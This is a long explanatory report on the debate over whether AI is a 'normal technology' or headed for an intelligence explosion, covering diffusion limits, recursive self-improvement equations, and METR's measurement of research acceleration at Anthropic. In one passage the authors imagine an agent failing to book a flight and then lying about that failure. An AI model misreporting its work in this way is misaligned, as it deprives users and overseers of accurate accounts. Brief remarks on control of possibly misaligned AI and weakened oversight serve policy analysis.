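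The alternative is nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands. Governments can limit the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling enriched uranium, but Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent bottleneck for AI, because the main techniques are widely known and rivals catch up within months. They consider export controls on chips a modest measure that does little to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. To do more, a government would have to license new models, restrict those that anyone can download, and impose stricter rules as AI improved. That would concentrate power over what people may build and publish, and the restrictions would fall mostly on people who had done nothing wrong. It would also leave society depending on a single barrier. If someone found a much cheaper way to train models, many people would gain dangerous capabilities at once, in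 a country that had not prepared for them.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts their account of the labour market but not of risk. He argues that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its makers do not foresee, which could justify stopping companies from selling some products. In their reply, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Slow diffusion therefore does not support their case on misuse, which depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.

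Slow diffusion may even hurt resilience. A criminal can use a new model the day it comes out, while a hospital has to find the money, hire someone and test the update. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that American governments have invested little in resilience, because it requires many agencies to cooperate in a system full of veto points. Their objection that nonproliferation gains only a few months also depends on pace. A few months matter little at today's speed, but at a research multiplier of 10, three months would contain two and a half years of ordinary progress in algorithms. Defenders with access to the best models could do a lot in that time.

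### The 2026 qualification

In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor said their thesis would hold even if AI began to improve itself, and acknowledged only in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. By July 2026, Narayanan had made this condition part of the main claim. He said in the keynote that the framework is correct and useful "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement.

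Narayanan takes companies' plans for such a loop seriously, but doubts that reaching it would put everyone out of work. He thinks people conflate four things that need not arrive together: recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. The term "recursive self-improvement" is itself vague. It could mean a program that tries thousands of small changes to a model and keeps the ones that work, which researchers have had for years. It could also mean AI that replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people who now contribute ideas to the field.

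He expects near-term self-improvement to make AI faster and cheaper, because a computer can check whether those improvements have succeeded. Judgment and creativity are much harder to check, so training improves them less. METR's finding in November that models could not design a useful AI evaluation fits this argument. But the two kinds of work overlap, since a mathematical proof can be highly original and still easy for a computer to check.

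Narayanan says today's models already have the potential to transform the economy, and that the obstacles lie outside the models. In software, for example, people have to work out what customers need before they write code, then test the result, fit it into other systems and answer for it. He estimates that coding and debugging were only about a third of the work to begin with. If AI did that third ten times faster and everything else stayed the same, a project would take 70% of the time it takes now, or 67% if the coding were instant. Cheaper software creates demand for more software, so even these savings need not mean fewer jobs.

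Clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years, delay new drugs in the same way. These examples make it hard to believe that a single laboratory result could put most office workers out of work within a year. They are weaker evidence on whether the same result could be dangerous, because the events of *AI 2027* take place mostly inside one company and a few parts of government.

### Could AI do the work of adoption itself?

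All the speed limits after invention depend on people doing the adopting. People had to rearrange their jobs around earlier technologies, but, as Second Thoughts points out, a flexible enough AI might adapt to the job. It could read a company's files, ask the staff how things are done, write the software that connects it to the old systems and train its own users. The AI Futures Project goes further and expects superintelligent AI to help persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape. In the 24-year example, AI would then shorten every stage, and capability pace would matter a great deal.

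Agents are already getting better at the sustained effort this would take. In May 2026, Narayanan and colleagues criticized Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system for about $900, noting that the "single prompt" behind it was thousands of lines long. But they accepted the project as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

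Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the important bottlenecks lie outside the AI, so improving its design cannot remove them. Factory owners once hoped to replace a steam engine with an electric motor and change nothing else, and Narayanan thinks "drop-in" AI workers will disappoint in the same way. AI also seldom speeds up the parts of a job that cause delays, because earlier technologies have already made the easy savings. The remaining delays often come from legal requirements, or from contests in which both sides get the same new tool. For example, if AI helps every lawyer write longer briefs, cases do not end any sooner.

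This argument is convincing where the obstacle is permission or time. Improving a model does not give it a medical licence, allow it to accept legal liability or shorten a five-year trial to one year. The argument is less convincing where the obstacle is work that has to be done. Narayanan lists connecting AI to old systems and writing down what experienced staff know as barriers, but a capable agent might do both. New companies could also avoid much of the reorganisation by building around AI from the start, and then take customers from older companies, as Uber took them from taxi firms.

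Second Thoughts reduces the view to a prediction that AI will not quickly become general and capable enough to break the historical pattern, and a choice not to remove humans from control for the sake of speed. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree, calling their thesis "as much a prescription as a prediction". They write that many limits on AI's power are, "and should be", external to it. But a legislature can repeal a licensing rule, and a company can stop checking what its AI agents do. If competition pushes enough legislatures and companies to do so, AI will spread much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor predict, even if their advice was good.

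## Positions between the two

The two camps agree on more than their titles suggest. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini looked for predictions about the next few years on which the camps strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. Carlini then wrote the first draft of the teams' joint essay, which Asterisk published that November.

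### Normal until strong AGI

Both teams think AI will remain a normal technology only until strong AGI arrives. Until then, when AI automates a task, the people who did it can usually move to another, and another step becomes the bottleneck. Research speeds up, but not dramatically, and industries hand over tasks as they come to trust AI with them. Strong AGI would break this pattern because it could move to the next task at least as well as people can.

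The teams also agree on many policies. They want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test AI systems during and after training, and governments to hire enough experts to follow what companies are doing. They think AI's spread through the economy is generally good, but they don't think today's AI should control nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. They consider a secret intelligence explosion dangerous. They would also treat every AI as possibly misaligned, though they disagree about whether control methods would work on a superhuman one.

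The main remaining disagreement is whether a company can build strong AGI in a laboratory, for example by training larger language models. Narayanan and Kapoor think it can't, because they see strong AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment, so building it would depend on slow learning from use. They accept that if someone builds and deploys strong AGI within a decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. *AI 2027* holds that AI companies will more likely than not automate AI research and reach superintelligence within that decade. If strong AGI can be built in a laboratory, capability can advance far ahead of use, but if it can't, slow diffusion holds capability back too.

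theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, reduces the whole dispute to whether AI will come to cover the full range of human ability. Suppose AI does every job better than a person, and the better worker always gets the job. Then AI also gets any new jobs that automation creates, and nothing is left for people except a small market for things made by humans. The weak step is the assumption that the better worker always gets the job, since licensing rules, or people's wish to stay in control, could keep AI out.

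### How the shared predictions fared in 2026

The teams' shared expectation that AI would soon top most existing benchmarks, possibly by 2027 or 2028, no longer looks bold. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated it most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but anyone who allowed six to 18 months for what they promised in six would have forecast well.

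Both teams also expected AI to still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In mathematics, that prediction failed within about a year. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes two of the results. An AI system solved one of the Millennium Prize problems with a computer-checked proof, and in November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. These results are weaker evidence about biology or chemistry because neither needed an experiment, and Narayanan and Kapoor's feedback loop with the real world matters more in those fields.

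The prediction about everyday tasks has held up better. None of the authors would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They imagine it getting lost in the menus and then lying about its failure. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents have become only slightly more consistent in two years, which fits the prediction.

The agreement on dates has not lasted. In the essay, everyone thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, although the *AI 2027* team agreed "only barely". A year later, in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo said full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027.

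### An explosion across the whole economy

Kokotajlo's opponent in that episode was Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu worked at Epoch AI before founding Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work, so they have had a commercial interest in what they predict. They expect explosive economic growth but think it will come from automating ordinary jobs. In Patel's *AGI is still 30 years away* (April 2025), Besiroglu compared talk of an intelligence explosion to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but farming, transport, law, finance and cities also had to change.

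Erdil and Matthew Barnett make the economic case in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. American labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. By their estimate, private research contributed about 0.2 percentage points of that and public research about the same, so research explains only about a fifth of the growth. Additional capital, such as machines and buildings, explains about half. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so a company that can automate work will find most of its customers outside research.

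They also think research is harder to automate than it looks. They judged that abstract reasoning alone would let AI do only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, including only one of the five most important. An AI that could do the whole job could therefore do most other jobs too. But medical scientists are a poor stand-in for AI researchers, who don't handle toxic chemicals or tissue samples. Erdil answers that AI research involves vague instructions and huge codebases, unlike the tidy problems developers use to test their models.

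Even fully automated researchers would need computing power for experiments. This is the main reason Erdil and Barnett doubt a "software-only singularity", in which AI rapidly improves its own software on a fixed stock of chips. How far it could go depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Let *L* be research effort and *C* computing power, both set to 1 today. If the two carry equal weight, a standard economic formula for research output is

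R = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate that σ is 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. With that value, and with computing power held fixed, even an unlimited number of AI researchers would raise output only about fivefold. If σ were 1 or more, output would have no ceiling. They admit that nobody has a good estimate for AI research, so the manufacturing figure shows how a bottleneck could work but not whether AI research has one.

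If such a ceiling exists, raising it requires more chips, data centres and power stations. On this view, diffusion pays for them. As AI takes over ordinary work, the economy grows, and owners reinvest the output in computing power that makes AI better. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) assumed that AI would at first need at least as much computing power to do all remote work as the brains of the people who do it now. He roughly estimated that in 20 years, spending $10 trillion a year could buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains. At the end of 2024, all of NVIDIA's data-centre chips together had about one 25,000th of that amount.

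Such a build-up would be hard to hide, unlike OpenBrain's internal models in *AI 2027*. Erdil and Barnett expect waves of job losses across many industries before AI transforms growth or medicine, so voters would have strong opinions about AI well before its effects were greatest.

Erdil's forecast has moved closer to Kokotajlo's. In April 2025 he expected that AI could do all remote work by around 2045. He gave about a 10% chance that, within the next decade, algorithms would improve ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubled. In the debate with Kokotajlo on 27 November 2026, his median for full automation was 2040, and he gave "maybe" a 10–20% chance of a software-only singularity over the next three years. Kokotajlo put that chance above 50%. The 2025 and 2026 questions differ slightly, but Erdil takes a sudden acceleration more seriously than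 he did. According to Patel, the two agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different and that society needs a plan in either case.

It is less clear what further evidence would change Erdil's mind. In 2025, Besiroglu said that finishing an unfamiliar game from the online shop Steam would be a "substantial update", because it takes perception, planning and persistence in a new setting. Erdil now expects AI to beat any game on Steam by next year, yet his date for full automation is still 14 years away. He also said in 2025 that he had never seen a reasoning model produce a mathematical idea that would interest a mathematician, but the proofs of 2026 have made that argument much harder to defend. He and Besiroglu could still appeal to Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. On that view, AI was always likely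 to master mathematics early, and its success there is weak evidence that it can do the rest of a job.

### Right about the direction

Williams, who writes the blog Conspicuous Cognition, separates two kinds of claim that the debate usually treats as one. People who expect superintelligence soon make claims about direction: AI will increasingly build better AI, become superhuman and transform the world. They also make claims about speed and scale, such as a century of technological progress in a decade. Williams is sympathetic to sceptics, but thinks their best arguments challenge only the claims about speed and scale. On these arguments, AI may improve itself more slowly, superintelligence may be more uneven and the transformation may be more gradual than those people expect.

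Williams calls this "responsible AI scepticism". It accepts that AI is improving fast and that machines could in principle do whatever human brains do. One of his reasons for doubt is that extraordinary events are rare, so a prediction of the fastest transformation in history needs extraordinary evidence. But that rule has misled forecasters about capabilities. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it achieved one in July 2025. Williams cites this case himself and says that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is conclusive. The rule is better justified for predictions about how fast society will change, because success in a mathematics competition does not show how quickly hospitals can reorganise.

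Agreeing about direction leaves most of the dispute between the pace-first and diffusion-first views unresolved, because that dispute is mostly about speed. A legislature would have chances to act during a 20-year loop that it would not have during a two-year one. Williams's distinction matters most for decisions that make sense at either speed. For example, a government that expects superhuman AI eventually has reason to train inspectors and write rules now, even if it doubts every predicted date.

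### Whether an explosion is the right question

In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith complains that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent an explosion. He sets out the evidence on both sides, including Naam's argument from diminishing returns and METR's guess that AI itself caused about 80% of a recent acceleration at Anthropic. But he is increasingly sceptical that people should be having this discussion at all. Two months earlier, in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026), he had named other priorities: making sceptics "properly scared" and making China scared too.

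A calculation supports him. Suppose there is no explosion and METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months. In two years, a horizon of 27 hours would grow about a hundredfold to 2,700 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work. An AI that could do a year of a skilled hacker's work would be dangerous however it came about, and governments would have had only two years to prepare. Much of what they would need, such as secure software and an understanding with China, would be useful with or without a feedback loop.

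Still, the question matters for what governments should regulate. In a 2026 note, Narayanan argues that AI could do every task that people know how to specify without causing a sudden break. People would still do the hard-to-specify work between those tasks, and this bottleneck would help them stay in control. Full recursive self-improvement could remove that bottleneck. He therefore thinks that regulating a closed loop, in which AI builds its own successor, would be much better than limiting computing power. Although Narayanan doubts that an explosion is close, he wants regulators to watch for this loop, whereas Smith wants people to talk about it less.

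Besiroglu has named his own tests, and Narayanan and Kapoor have said what would count against their view. The other tests in this table follow from the arguments.

| Position | What drives outcomes | What evidence would change its holders' minds |
|---|---|---|
| The joint essay in Asterisk | Diffusion before strong AGI, and capability after it | For Narayanan and Kapoor, strong AGI within a decade. For the *AI 2027* authors, full automation of AI research that barely speeds it up |
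| Erdil and Besiroglu | Automation across the economy, which pays for more computing power | Software that keeps improving rapidly on a fixed stock of chips, AI that finishes unfamiliar games, or $500 billion in revenue for OpenAI |
| Williams | AI's growing abilities set the direction, while speed and scale remain uncertain | On speed, automated research that produces superhuman AI within a few years. On direction, a long stall despite heavy investment |
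| Smith | How seriously sceptics and China take the danger, more than whether there is an explosion | Good evidence that the worst dangers arise only after an explosion |

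## Does automated AI research speed up its own progress?

Kokotajlo and Erdil put different odds on a software explosion largely because they disagree about recursive self-improvement, specifically whether each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner. Hardly anyone doubts that AI now helps its developers, but until 2026 there was almost no data on whether improvements speed up later ones. Since then, METR has spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, and Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on their own research.

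### The loop in one equation

Economists already had a way to think about this. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, asked under what conditions AI that helps to produce new ideas could cause runaway growth. A simple version of the model fits on one line. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, meaning how much performance it gets from a given amount of computing power. Then

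growth rate of A = c × R^a × A^(−b)

Here *R* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent *a* measures how much extra effort helps. Doubling the effort doubles the growth rate if *a* is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if *a* is 0.5. The exponent *b* measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If *b* is 1, the growth rate from the same effort halves each time the software doubles in quality.

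While people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does it, better software means more research, so *R* grows in proportion to *A*. Replacing *R* with *A* gives a growth rate proportional to A^(a−b), so progress accelerates only if *a* exceeds *b*. The table sets *b* to 1 and assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| | First doubling | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling |
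|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1.2 | 12 months | 10.4 months | 6.9 months | 3.4 months |
| a = 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| a = 0.7 | 12 months | 14.8 months | 27.6 months | 78 months |

Each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last at 1.2, and about 23% more at 0.7. The times in the top row shrink so quickly that any number of doublings would fit into less than eight years, so mathematically *A* becomes infinite. Real software would reach some limit first, but it might improve enormously before then.

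A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress a great deal. Suppose research effort depends on software quality and on something outside the loop that grows steadily, such as the supply of chips. In the long run, the loop then multiplies the growth rate by 1/(1 − a/b). With *a* at 0.7 and *b* at 1, progress is 3.3 times as fast as it would be without the loop, and it stays at that speed. AI could therefore triple the pace of AI progress without setting off an explosion, so a speed-up is not by itself evidence that *a* exceeds *b*.

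### Why experiments hold the loop back

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Suppose labour and computing power count equally, so that R = L^½ × C^½. If AI multiplies the labour while the stock of chips stays fixed, *R* grows only with the square root of *A*. This halves the exponent, so an *a* of 1.2 has the effect of 0.6, and the accelerating row of the table becomes a slowing one. The loop would then need an *a* above 2 to sustain itself.

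This formula, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, is fairly favourable to the loop because unlimited labour still produces unlimited research. The stricter formula that Erdil and Barnett use caps research output at about five times today's level.

In practice, though, the stock of chips is growing. Thomas Kwa of METR puts the growth of computing power at about threefold a year. If computing power has a weight of 0.45 in research, this multiplies research effort by about 1.6 a year, regardless of AI's effect on research labour.

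### Two models of automated research

The AI Futures Project's forecasting model divides the automation of AI research into two stages. In the first, AI takes over coding, and the stage ends with an "Automated Coder". The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* defines this as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. People still decide which experiments to run, and computing power still limits how many they can run. In the second stage, AI also surpasses people at research taste, the ability to choose good experiments, and research accelerates again. This stage matters most for an intelligence explosion because better experiments get more out of the same chips.

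The model uses METR's time horizon to estimate when coding will be fully automated. This makes it very sensitive to the "doubling difficulty growth factor", a parameter that sets whether each doubling of the time horizon comes faster than the one before. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Kwa notes that changing this parameter alone can move the predicted date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

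The forecast dates also depend heavily on personal judgment. In early 2026, Kokotajlo cut the 80%-success time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. This change, together with faster recent growth in time horizons, moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

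Kwa wrote the simpler model in about 15 hours. It leaves out time horizons and assumes that algorithms were becoming five times as efficient each year at the start of 2026. The central quantity is *f*, the share of research tasks that AI can do. In the model, AI does its share so fast that people spend all their time on the rest, which multiplies the output of human labour by 1/(1 − f). Researchers get twice as much done when *f* is 0.5 and 100 times as much when it is 0.99.

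| | AI Futures Model | METR's simpler model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 33 | 8 |
| Main measure of progress | Time horizon | Efficiency of algorithms |
| Coding and research taste | Two stages | One pool of tasks |
| Can AI automate every task? | Yes | No, it only gets closer and closer |
| Can growth speed up without faster growth in inputs? | Yes | No |

The simpler model's median date for 99% automation of AI research is in 2032, even though its feedback loop is always too weak to sustain itself. Once AI does most tasks, better software raises effective labour with an exponent of at most 0.67, and effective labour raises research with an exponent of at most 0.35. Their product is at most about 0.23, while the exponent for ideas getting harder to find is never below 0.3. Computing power from new chips makes up the difference. Kwa assumes that it grows 2.6-fold every year until 2029 and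 more slowly after that, and finds that this growth adds more to research output than the growth in labour does.

Even so, in most of the simulations research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. Kwa suspects that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. Much of the gap between "fast" and "medium" forecasts therefore comes from research taste, which Kwa leaves out and nobody has measured well.

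Neither model is much more reliable than its inputs. Kwa calls the parameter values "basically educated guesses" and doubts that anyone can test the model against past data, because AI automated so little research before 2025. Measurements from inside AI companies are the obvious remedy.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The most thorough measurement so far comes from METR. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens (the units in which developers measure AI use). The data covered unreleased models, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*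 (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate that readers can inspect uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

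| Basis for the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment, using unpublished evidence too | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise the team |

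The main estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests, because the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and not the choice of which models to include. The estimate can fall as low as 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, if METR changes its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's index may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the 1.4 figure would be too low.

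METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Given the 1.9 figure, this means AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not among the other causes. It thinks factors other than AI mattered more in late 2025, and Brinsa reports that one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. Another researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more.

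AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggest it soon could. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress accelerating further over the next year. That finding bears directly on the exponents, since a shortage of computing power for experiments is the main reason to expect the loop to stall, but it is also one of the hardest findings to check.

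Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to METR, Anthropic also dropped a planned check, midway through, of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work.

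Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling of progress as a threshold, so it matters whether the true figure is just under or just over 2. In August the company said publicly that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report added that it might well have done so, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In a separate review of that report (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

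### Other explanations for the speed-up

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), suggests that the same trend may instead reflect a training method that benefited Anthropic a year after it benefited OpenAI. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trains by reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Nobody attributed that change to coding agents, which were not good enough at the time. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024 but a very similar one in late 2025.

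This would explain why the speed-up shrinks to 1.4 times when METR includes every developer. It also fits METR's belief that other factors mattered in late 2025. METR responds that AI has since become the main cause, but its reasons are among the evidence that Anthropic redacted. The length of the speed-up doesn't settle whether AI is the main cause either, since OpenAI's faster trend also lasted.

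A sudden improvement in one model could also produce part of the effect. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fits it quite well. A jump followed by growth at the earlier rate fits badly, because the newest internal models continue the steeper line.

A further acceleration would be much better evidence of a strong feedback loop. If Anthropic got a one-time benefit from a training method, its progress should stay at about twice the old rate. A strong loop should instead raise the rate to three or four times the old one as the models improve, without faster growth in computing power.

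### What task counts and code counts show

OpenAI has published more of its own data. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In November, a second OpenAI report with the same main title (2026) estimated that agents now complete, without help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff give them.

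Suppose agents did 46% of a researcher's work without taking up any human time. The researcher would finish in 54% of the time, which makes labour about 1.85 times as productive. The true gain is probably smaller, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and then have to check the results. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) also reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved complex code for running finished models. A company needs both kinds of work, so the harder one can delay the whole project.

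Running agents also takes money and chips. OpenAI's heaviest users run up as much as $23,000 a day in computing bills for coding agents, and chips are not available for experiments while they are running agents.

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its engineers merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa has tried to estimate the actual gain with a Cobb-Douglas formula, assuming that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't help with the other half. Under those assumptions, eight times as much code makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

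The estimated gain in research productivity hardly changes even if code and the rest of research are hard to substitute for each other, like left and right shoes. In that case, researchers would shift their time from coding to other work. To produce eight times as much code in less time, they would need a very large speed-up in coding, about 23-fold in one of Kwa's examples, and that would free enough hours to make them about 2.75 times as productive. Across a wide range of assumptions, the productivity multiplier stays within about 3% of 2.8.

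The weak assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In an early METR experiment, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, eight times as many lines is only about 4.4 times as much useful code, and Kwa's estimate drops to around 2. Some of the code may also be barely useful, such as a data-viewing web page that nobody would have built by hand. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

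These estimates are of researchers' productivity, not the speed of research. Kwa cites a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which labour has an exponent of 0.55 and computing power has an exponent of 0.45. Under that formula, making researchers 2.8 times as productive speeds up research only about 1.8 times, and doubling its speed would require making them 3.5 times as productive.

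Experiments would be more convincing than any of this, but they are becoming harder to run because, as AI becomes more useful, fewer people will agree to work without it. METR's trial in early 2025 found that AI made experienced programmers take 19% longer, although they believed it had made them faster. METR (2026) repeated the trial with newer tools. The ten returning programmers took about 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less. METR does not trust either number because many programmers refused to join a trial that required them to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join also held back tasks they did not want to do without it.

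Surveys avoid that problem but rely on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them. In METR's early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median estimates were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. METR's own staff, who know best how badly people judge these effects, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

### From a doubling to an explosion

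Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment, thinks the doubling at Anthropic is far more dramatic than it sounds. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she infers from the doubling how much AI must be helping each researcher.

Overall progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If each contributes half, and compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for algorithmic progress. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments, so if the two count equally, researchers must be four to nine times as productive. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new speed. Cotra settles on a productivity gain of about 10 times, roughly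 as if every researcher had ten days for each calendar day. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times.

The polls are weak support, because METR treats them as very loose evidence and programmers have a poor record of judging their own speed. Kwa's estimate implies a smaller speedup. If researchers are 2.5 times as productive, the same calculation run forwards has algorithms improving about 1.6 times as fast and overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast. Kwa's figure covers coding alone and comes from several months earlier, so AI may have helped much more by October. If it didn't, either something besides AI caused much of the doubling or there was no doubling.

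Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the doubling as reported and places the real world several months ahead of *AI 2027*. He notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The comparison with *AI 2027* depends on Cotra's conversion, because the scenario's multipliers apply only to algorithms. Algorithmic progress three times as fast would match the scenario's figure for January 2027.

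Cotra's larger claim is that "if acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". The dispute over *a* and *b* is about whether acceleration does compound. If *a* is half of *b*, the loop would double the pace of progress in the long run and then accelerate it no further. Anthropic's one doubling is as consistent with that outcome as with the start of an explosion.

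In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Wu (2026) estimates the strength of the loop in which better AI speeds up AI research. Wu models AI progress as a diagram of causes and effects, where the strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities around it. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Suppose AI that is 1% better raises research output by 0.5%, and 1% more research makes AI 0.6% better. A 1% improvement in AI then leads to a further improvement of only 0.3%, and the effect fades with each round. From a rough calculation with existing data, Wu finds that the real loops are not yet strong enough to sustain themselves but seem to be getting stronger. Wu also considers the possibility that AI improves at benchmarks for AI research without improving much at other valuable work, in which case the loop could run without producing broadly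 capable AI.

Naam (2026) is more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. AI is already helping to improve AI, but he estimates that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Progress requires exponentially more resources, and better AI may be necessary just to keep up the present pace. On this view, large gains in code output and completed tasks lead to much smaller improvements in models because returns diminish steeply.

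Naam wrote in September that there was no sign of runaway acceleration, which is hard to reconcile with the assessment METR published less than six weeks later. Naam estimates the strength of today's loop at 0.1 to 0.2, on a scale where a loop of strength 1 sustains itself. In the simple equation, a loop that weak raises the long-run pace of progress by 11% to 25%, whereas by METR's central figures AI has raised the pace by about 70%. A burst of automation can lift progress above its long-run rate for a while, so Naam could still be right if Anthropic's pace falls back. If that pace holds for another year or two without more help from chips or hiring, the loop must be considerably stronger than he thinks, and he says that he could be wrong.

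### Whether AI research is like mathematics

None of these estimates allows for AI that suddenly becomes much better at research. Patel expects this to happen, and expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI has advanced quickly, because both offer plenty of results that a computer can check. For example, a developer can measure how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel imagines that AI trained on such measures could make as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6.

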